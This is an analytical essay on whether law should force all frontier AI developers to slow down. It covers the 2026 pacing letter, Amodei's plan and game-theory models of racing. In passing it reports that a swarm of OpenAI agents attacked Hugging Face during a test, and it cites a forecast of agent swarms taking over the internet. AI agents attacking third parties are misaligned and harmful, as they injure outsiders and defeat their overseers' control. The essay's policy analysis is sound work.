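# The collective-action case for binding state authority over all frontier AI developers

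## What is the argument for binding every frontier AI developer by law?

Supporters of the collective-action case for binding state authority argue that only the state can restrain the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development, through a law that applies to every company training the most capable models, whether it agrees or not. These few companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Supporters say that each may prefer a slower and safer race, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. Promises do not hold for long under that pressure, and competition law makes a private deal among the companies risky. Researchers had made parts of this argument for years before it entered American politics in the summer and autumn of 2026.

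Suppose several haulage firms send trucks through the same village, and customers hire whichever firm delivers fastest, so the drivers speed. When a truck hits a pedestrian, the delivery harms someone who had no part in it. Economists call such a harm an externality. Now suppose that every haulier would like slower traffic, because crashes are expensive and good drivers quit. A haulier that slows down alone loses its customers, so they all keep speeding. In a collective-action problem like this one, each party acts in its own interest and helps to produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. If the hauliers agree to slow down and one of them speeds anyway, that haulier defects.

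Each haulier could voluntarily pledge to keep to a certain speed, but nobody could fine a firm that later changed its pledge. The mayor could instead get the hauliers to sign a common limit. That would be a state-brokered agreement, and it wouldn't bind a firm that didn't sign. The third option, and the only one that is binding law, is for the council to pass a speed limit and fine every truck that breaks it, including the trucks of firms that opposed it.

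A frontier developer is a company or group that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It corresponds to the haulier with the heaviest trucks. The council may want to exempt vans by applying its limit only above a certain weight. For AI, the usual equivalent of weight is the amount of computation used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties begin. An open-weight model is like a truck whose maker gives away the blueprints. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can then run the model, modify it or remove its safeguards.

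### The six premises

1. Faster development adds risk, and part of that risk falls on people outside the company.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Voluntary promises to slow down therefore fail under pressure.
4. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, hinders a private deal.
5. A state can bind all the developers that matter.
6. The gain from binding them exceeds the cost of the coercion.

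Someone can accept this whole account of the race between AI developers and still oppose binding every developer by law, because a state might not be able to enforce the law against all of them or might use its power badly.

### Who makes the case

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, is an early academic statement of this diagnosis. It argues that competition gives each company a reason to develop faster and so weakens its reasons to develop carefully. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another, they share large gains from cooperating, a company loses little if it cooperates alone, a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, and everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates. The paper proposes correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating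 on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and strengthening the incentives to follow safety standards, none of which would legally limit the speed of development.

Seven years later, the companies' own employees made the same diagnosis in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".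 They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match.

The signatories ask for neither an immediate slowdown nor a law, so the letter is good evidence that insiders feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that the state should force everyone to. Some signatories went further in their own statements. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy described the request as something "not possible for the labs to do on their own", and Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, expected antitrust trouble. thezvi cites a count of 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, about 4 percent of the companies' combined staff. Half of those signatures came from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, while SpaceXAI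 was notably absent.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan to address this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Anthropic had long pursued what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and others compete with it on safety. Amodei wrote that the risks required more than this, because AI systems had begun to help build their own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

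The plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in strict order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
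- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, so far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

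Much of this could begin with pledges and brokered agreements, but Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this passage to attack it. The passage gives the basic argument for binding law, though the regulation it describes would reach only American companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he followed it on 30 November with five principles for legislation.

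Many opponents see the plan as a cartel. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses the large developers of seeking protection from competition, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him with approval. The Trump administration makes the same accusation, which Law360 reports under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Others object on grounds of national rivalry. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

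### What would defeat each premise

The Hugging Face attack lends some support to the claim that speed endangers outsiders, since the victim had no part in the race. The claim would be wrong if safety work could advance as fast as development at any speed, for instance because stronger models also do better safety research. It would also be wrong if the only people harmed were developers and customers who could foresee the harm and refuse to buy. Askell and colleagues illustrate why customers' caution may not be enough with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, since bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as buyers. Speed also matters more at some times than at others. Amodei himself thinks that slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones.

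How much a company loses by slowing alone depends on the value of being first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) assumes the companies face this dilemma. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate first-mover advantage but acknowledged that it may not exist, since a latecomer can build on the leader's research and enter a better-understood market. Sales figures could settle part of this. If a developer held back a strong model for many months and kept its customers, staff and investors, that would cast doubt on the first-mover advantage. A company with a very long lead could also give up some of it to be more cautious.

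Developers can keep a promise under considerable competitive pressure if it requires little sacrifice. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. OpenAI did pause model training after the July attack. But a pause after an accident is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it appears, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has other reasons to stop. A developer would refute the premise that competition defeats demanding promises if it kept such a promise while rivals pulled ahead, did so for long enough to matter, and let independent outsiders confirm it.

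Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law restricts coordination on AI safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a regulator or court could treat a pacing deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious issues under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A formal clearance for an actual limit on pace would disprove the premise that antitrust law prevents such deals. If antitrust were the only obstacle, the obvious remedy would be an antitrust waiver, a legal assurance that lets competitors coordinate, and no mandate would be needed. The case for compulsion therefore also depends on the claim that some developers would refuse to sign an agreement or would break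 it.

The case for a binding law assumes that the state can reach every frontier developer, which at first appears feasible. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a law can single them out. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Enforcement could be blunt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that during a temporary pause the government could make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. This premise fails if comparable models come from developers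 that have moved abroad, from rival states, or from groups too small or scattered to find. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's concession that American pacing can last only as long as the American lead over China. Political institutions may also act too slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

The premise that the benefits outweigh the harms is the hardest to test, because the benefits rest on forecasts. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. He also expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which implies that delay could lead to avoidable deaths. Other harms include weaker competition and the risk that officials misuse their power. The premise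 would be much weaker if a slowdown produced no advance in safety, or if evidence showed that the danger is small. Supporters still need to substantiate that danger. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei never shows how he arrived at his forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) answers this kind of objection with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when the harm may be irreversible. The principle lowers the proof a government needs before it acts, but does not establish how much delay the reduction in risk justifies.

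### Two arguments that supporters run together

In one version of the case, the law helps companies that want to be bound. Askell and colleagues argued that responsible development is a collective-action problem if companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, and they believed many do. The law would then mainly assure each company that the others will comply. Fairly light measures might be enough, such as an antitrust waiver and an agreement with inspections and penalties that the companies accept in advance.

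This version of the argument needs evidence about what companies want, which is hard to get. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own benefit. But a refusal would not show this, because the collective-action argument is that a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Public support for a law is also weak evidence. Il Foglio observes that a constraint a company already accepts becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to rivals, so a sincere company and a scheming one could ask for the same statute. Support for terms that hurt the company asking for them would be stronger evidence, such as a limit that most restricts the current leader, or inspectors whom the company neither picks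 nor pays.

The other version of the argument is that the law should protect outsiders from companies that would rather race. It does not depend on what developers want or on antitrust law. It applies even without a race, since a monopolist would also spend too little on preventing harm to others. Karpf (2026) argues along these lines in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that Amodei is sincere but still rejects self-regulation, pointing out that banks have supervisors on their premises only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Druzin and colleagues make a legal version of the argument. They argue that the right to life in international human rights law already gives states a duty to regulate AI that may threaten human survival. Such a law needs standards set by public authorities, inspectors with no stake in the company, and heavy penalties. The case for it depends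 on how large the danger to outsiders is and how much the law would reduce it.

The two versions can lead to different speeds. Hauliers who are free to agree among themselves might settle on fifty kilometres an hour, which saves them fuel and repairs, while the villagers want thirty. An agreement among AI developers would likewise reflect the harm they do to one another and to their own business, and could leave the public with more risk than it would accept. A waiver could therefore fully solve the companies' problem while only partly solving the outsiders' problem.

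Amodei's essay draws on both versions of the argument. His request for help with antitrust law belongs to the version about willing companies, while his remark about unwilling companies goes beyond it. The two cases also overlap, because one holdout can keep several willing companies racing. A law that compels the holdout then benefits both those companies and the public. Four company heads favoured pacing in September, which suggests that many companies may be willing. But their endorsements required little of them and do not commit developers that have yet to reach the frontier. A legislator who wants to cover those developers as well has to rely on the argument about danger to outsiders.

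## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

AI developers who would all prefer a slower race may need a law that forces them to slow down, or they may need only proof that their rivals are slowing down too. Which they need depends largely on how dangerous racing is for the developers themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races. Askell and colleagues use "collective-action problem" loosely enough to cover both games, since they ask only whether each party does better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. Showing that developers face a collective-action problem therefore doesn't show that the state has to force them out of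 it.

### One example at three levels of danger

Suppose two firms each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each earns 5. If only one races, it takes business from the other and earns 8 while the other earns 2, with a probability p of disaster. If both race, neither gains on the other, so each earns 5, with a probability q of disaster. A disaster leaves both firms with nothing. The numbers are only illustrative.

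A firm's expected payoff is its payoff without a disaster multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. At p = 5 percent, for example, a firm that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6.

| | Lower danger | Higher danger | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if one firm races (p) | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of disaster if both race (q) | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| If the rival holds back, a firm expects | 5 by restraint, 7.6 by racing | 5 by restraint, 4.8 by racing | 5 by restraint, 2.4 by racing |
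| If the rival races, a firm expects | 1.9 by restraint, 4.5 by racing | 1.2 by restraint, 2.5 by racing | 0.6 by restraint, 0.25 by racing |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint always pays |

At the lower level of danger, a firm gains an extra 2.6 by racing, whatever its rival does. A law can remove this incentive if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the state imposes it, is above 2.6. A fine of 10 that offenders pay one time in four would fall just short, at 2.5. Inspections without penalties would not help, because a firm that knew its rival was holding back would still race, with an expected payoff of 7.6.

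At the higher level of danger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither firm gains by switching alone. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, so credible proof that the other side is restraining itself may be enough to secure it. Askell and colleagues' general test weights the payoffs from cooperating and defecting by the probability that the other side cooperates. With these numbers, a firm should hold back only if it is at least 87 percent sure that its rival will, so the proof has to be strong. At 80 percent it should still race, because the expected loss from holding back alone is greater than the expected gain from mutual restraint.

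A fairly mild law could make up for missing trust here. With an expected penalty of 0.65, a firm would need to be only 43 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, down from 87 percent. A penalty above 1.3 would make restraint the better choice even if the rival races. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

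At the extreme level of danger, each firm does best by holding back whether or not its rival races, so the firms need no law for their own sake. This is true only if a second racer adds a great deal of danger. If one racer were as dangerous as two, a firm whose rival was already racing would always do better to join in.

Firms have less to gain from a law in the prisoner's dilemma, where they most need compulsion, than in the assurance game. Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint raises each firm's payoff by only 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2.5 in the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a legislator would therefore have to justify the law mainly by the one-in-ten chance of a disaster that also hurts outsiders.

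The example also assumes that the firms choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, the threat of racing later can support restraint now, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows for two firms.

### How much danger turns one game into the other

In the example, the prisoner's dilemma ends when p, the probability of disaster, reaches 37.5 percent, because 8 × 0.625 = 5. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general rule. Let W be how much better winning is than nobody building the technology, and let D be how much worse a disaster is. Racing alone beats mutual restraint only while p is below W / (W + D). In the example W is 3 and D is 5, which again gives 37.5 percent. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 1 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad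 it is to lose the race.

The essay concludes that people should stop calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, because most heads of Western frontier developers take the danger seriously enough for restraint to be stable. It mainly discusses the United States and China, but the arithmetic also applies to firms. A reader objected in the comments that winning could be as good as a disaster would be bad, particularly for a leader who hopes that advanced AI will save them from ageing and death.

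The large ratios count human extinction as a loss, but a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A company run strictly for its shareholders could therefore remain in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is great enough that its own chief executive would personally want to stop. Askell and colleagues doubt that companies are run so strictly for shareholders, because the people who run and staff them care about the effects of their products.

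### When the firms disagree about the danger

Nobody knows p and q, so each firm acts on its own estimates. Suppose one firm believes the lower-danger figures and its rival believes the higher-danger ones. The optimistic firm races whatever its rival does. The worried firm would hold back if the other did, but it can see that the other will race. By its own estimates, it then expects 2.5 from racing and 1.2 from holding back, so it races too. More openness would not help, since it would only confirm to the worried firm that its rival is going to race.

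Askell and colleagues describe the same chain of effects. A company that underestimates the danger expects less harm from exploiting others' restraint. More cautious companies therefore expect it to exploit them, and expect more harm if it gets ahead. One remedy is to correct mistaken beliefs about the risk. That would work well if the optimistic company is wrong and can be persuaded, but less well if the evidence is thin enough for reasonable people to disagree.

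Public statements suggest that company heads do see the risk differently. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". In these remarks, none of them distinguishes the danger when one company races from the danger when several do, so we cannot infer which game each man thinks he is playing.

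Disagreement about the danger strengthens the case for a binding law over an antitrust waiver. A waiver lets worried firms reassure each other, but it doesn't stop an optimistic firm that would race anyway. A legal penalty has to be large enough to deter the least worried firm. In the example, even a firm that saw no danger would gain only 3 by racing, so an expected penalty above 3 would deter every firm.

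### How the number of firms matters

Assurance is harder with more rivals. In the assurance game above, a firm with one rival has to be 87 percent sure that the rival will show restraint. If it has four rivals, and any one of them can undo the others' restraint by racing, it has to be more than 96 percent sure of each, assuming the rivals decide independently and the payoffs stay the same.

In most formal models, more competitors mean more danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and it chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which runs from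 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also takes a bigger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when each team sets its safety at μ / (e × n). If the formula gives more than 1, each team sets its safety at 1. Once safety is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves it.

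Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' skill makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, but they can make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

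In an assurance game, each firm needs to know that its rival is keeping to a limit. It doesn't need to know how far the rival has got, which is the knowledge that creates the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An inspector could certify compliance without revealing capabilities, although rivals would probably learn something about them from product releases anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the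 Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

The critical number also matters for regulation. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety reverses at that number. With few competitors, richer firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to what critics accuse the large developers of wanting.

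Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. This can't happen in the two-firm example, where each firm either races or doesn't. If firms can choose how fast to go, one firm's restraint may slow the others even without a law.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on the share of computing power devoted to research would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk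 falls much less.

Gan separates two reasons for racing: developers are in a contest to finish first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest before the other reason closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The contest's share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over both orders of removal, and to 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. A law that made finishing first less valuable might therefore achieve much of what a limit on speed would, but the model's results are too sensitive to its assumptions to estimate how much.

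Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the contest so that the three developers would race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model estimates how much a common rule could change if real developers are racing and the scenario is roughly right, but it cannot show that they are racing. Gan also leaves out customers' gains from faster AI and from competition, so the result does not establish that a slower or more concentrated industry would be better overall.

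### When forced caution does harm

In the two-firm example, each firm earns 5 if both race, before counting the danger, and the same if both hold back. But faster development could bring useful products sooner. If mutual racing earned each firm 6, with a 10 percent chance of disaster, each would expect 5.4, and a law imposing restraint would leave both worse off.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) maps out when this happens by simulating developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careful developers pay for safety and advance at speed 1. Careless ones advance at a higher speed, s, but each risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. A third kind starts careful and then copies its rival's last move.

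When a large prize is close, the cost of safety and the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Two careless developers reach and share the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, so caution is better for the group only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer competing with a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half. Because of this extra temptation, caution spreads on its own only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

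If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the developers do best by taking the risk, and a law that forces caution reduces their average earnings. Above 78 percent, they become careful without a law. Between the two, they would do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. This middle range grows with more than two developers in each race, because a single careless one can take the prize from all the others.

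If the prize is far away, developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, and at some lower levels of risk they are more careful than is good for the group. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking under those conditions. A legislator who wants to use their results would therefore need to know how close the prize is and how dangerous carelessness is, and developers dispute both.

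The warning about harmful regulation is weaker for AI than it first appears, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. In their main model, only the careless developer suffers the setback, and in an extension the others in the race share it. Neither version includes harm outside the industry, such as deaths or a hacked hospital. Including such harm would lower the level of danger at which forced caution is worthwhile. There would still be some levels of danger at which regulation does more harm than good, because outsiders also benefit when medicines and other products arrive sooner.

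A later paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), models a race in which careful developers can slow down careless rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though doing so slows them down too. Such punishment reduces carelessness in the middle zone, and can work even when it is inefficient if it is strong enough. But where the risk is low, highly efficient punishment suppresses useful risk-taking. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem but usually reduce carelessness less in the middle zone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the level of risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high. They studied punishment by competitors, so their results apply to a state regulator only by analogy.

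### Can talk of a race create one?

Some critics object that "race" and "dilemma" are not neutral descriptions. Han and colleagues warn in the later paper that belief in an AI race may lead people to cut corners on safety, whether or not the race is real. Askell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own method of treating companies as if they cared only about profit "can be self-fulfilling". A company that constantly hears that its rivals will never slow down has less reason to slow down itself.

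The objection is strongest in an assurance game, where the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In the example, a firm that is 90 percent confident its rival will hold back does the same, but it races if talk of an unavoidable race lowers that confidence to 80 percent, even though nothing else has changed. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma could then help cause the racing that a prisoner's dilemma predicts. It could also mislead legislators into choosing heavy penalties where inspections would have been enough.

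Supporters of a binding law can reply that better language does not remove the real gains from racing. In the lower-danger case, a firm gains 2.6 by racing even if it trusts its rival completely. A firm that stops believing in the race while even one competitor carries on may lose. A law could also improve expectations directly, because each firm could expect the others to show restraint without relying on their goodwill.

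Giving a developer reliable proof that its main rivals are holding back, and seeing whether it holds back too, could partly settle the question. If it does, it had lacked assurance. If it speeds up to take advantage, then by its own view of the risks it gains from racing against restrained rivals, and only a penalty or a smaller prize would change its choice.

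## When can rival firms hold each other back without a law?

Unlike the two firms in the earlier example, AI developers choose their speed repeatedly, and when one speeds up, the others can speed up in reply. A firm that expects this may decide that speeding up isn't worth it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when such retaliation could replace a law. They assume that firms care only about profit, so any restraint in their model comes from self-interest.

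### How the model works

Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, and its current level is the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Because the risk comes from models that already exist, a pause above the threshold doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up.

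A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. Both firms' profits therefore grow when they advance at the same speed. The firms pace if both advance at speed g, which keeps capability in step with safety, and race if both advance at speed 1.

The hazard is the rate at which disaster threatens. A constant hazard of 0.9, for example, means a 59 percent chance of disaster over one unit of time. Because the hazard may rise as the firms move further beyond the threshold, the two economists summarize it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. It works like an average of the hazards along the way, with more weight on the early ones.

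### When racing and pacing are stable

If the firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this figure, the extra growth is worth the risk to them. A firm that races gets at least the payoff of a mutual race, whatever its rival does, so the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Above the second cutoff, only pacing, of the two, is still an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

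Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the hazard is constant, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. If the firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and each firm's future profits are worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its initial profit per unit of time. If they race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

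| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace, but they can still end up racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of a firm at the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, its profits are worth 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the paper's formulas give 0.370. The leader should pace if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will join in. It needs much less trust than the firm in the one-shot example, which had to be 87 percent sure, because it can start racing again if its rival doesn't cooperate.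 The two examples use different numbers, so the comparison is only rough.

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms prefer to race, and neither better information nor an antitrust waiver would change that. Only losses to outsiders can then justify a law. Racing gives the two firms a combined gain of about 0.07. If outsiders' losses are discounted at the firms' rate, a law that made the firms pace would be worthwhile once a disaster cost outsiders more than 0.77 times what one firm initially earns per unit of time. This threshold would be higher if the calculation included what customers gain from faster AI.

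Because both cutoffs are growth rates, they roughly indicate how dangerous a real race would have to be for retaliation to sustain pacing. Suppose racing adds 20 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, compared with pacing. Retaliation could then sustain pacing only if the hazard were at least 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster each year. Few people who put the total risk from AI at 10 or 20 percent would put the annual risk that high. Firms that cared only about profit would therefore probably race, although the model exaggerates their gain by assuming the extra growth continues forever.

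Some company heads nevertheless talk as if they were in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. They may fear much more than lost profits, and the model leaves those other fears out. But they also risk little by promising to pause if everyone else does, as long as nobody expects the others to pause.

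### How far retaliation can replace a law

Under the simplest threat, called a grim trigger, both firms pace until one of them breaks the pace, and then both race forever. The two economists show that this threat sustains pacing if, at every point, each firm expects more from continued pacing than from a race. They prove this for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, a firm might not want to carry out the threat.

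Like a fine, the threat of a retaliatory race makes defection unprofitable, but carrying it out is far more dangerous than collecting a fine. At a hazard of 0.9, the race exposes outsiders to a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. A firm could also start such a race by mistake if it misread its rival's progress. The model also allows a more forgiving strategy, in which a firm that falls behind races only until it catches up, while the leader waits for it.

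However, the leader will wait only if its rival can catch up soon enough. In the example at a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas put the limit for a leader on the threshold at about 0.59 units of time. A leader further ahead than that does better by racing forever. A long lead here makes the company less willing to wait for the others, even though it might seem to give the company room to be cautious.

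Firms can also wait too long to pause. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they would have to stand still, with the danger continuing, until safety research caught up. In the same example, they prefer to keep racing if that would take longer than about 0.12 units of time. If today's models are already well beyond what safety research can handle, firms that could once have restrained each other may no longer want to. A law could still make them pause, but they would have reason to oppose it.

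Cooperation between firms is also not always safe. If the firms are patient enough relative to the growth that racing brings, both can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing steadily. Each firm earns high profits while the other waits, and the threat of a permanent race deters both from breaking the arrangement. But the firm whose turn it is exceeds the safety threshold, which exposes outsiders to a risk that steady pacing would avoid.

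*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that relies on reward as well as retaliation. The trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when being first is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two competitors is within certain sizes. The paper considers great powers, but a leading AI developer could in principle offer a smaller one a similar deal.

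### When progress is hidden

Retaliation works only if rivals notice a defection, and developers often use their best models internally before they release them. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag, when the rival deploys its new model. A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead before its rival reacts, which it keeps once both are racing. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short. Below the lower cutoff it fails whatever the lag, and at or above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

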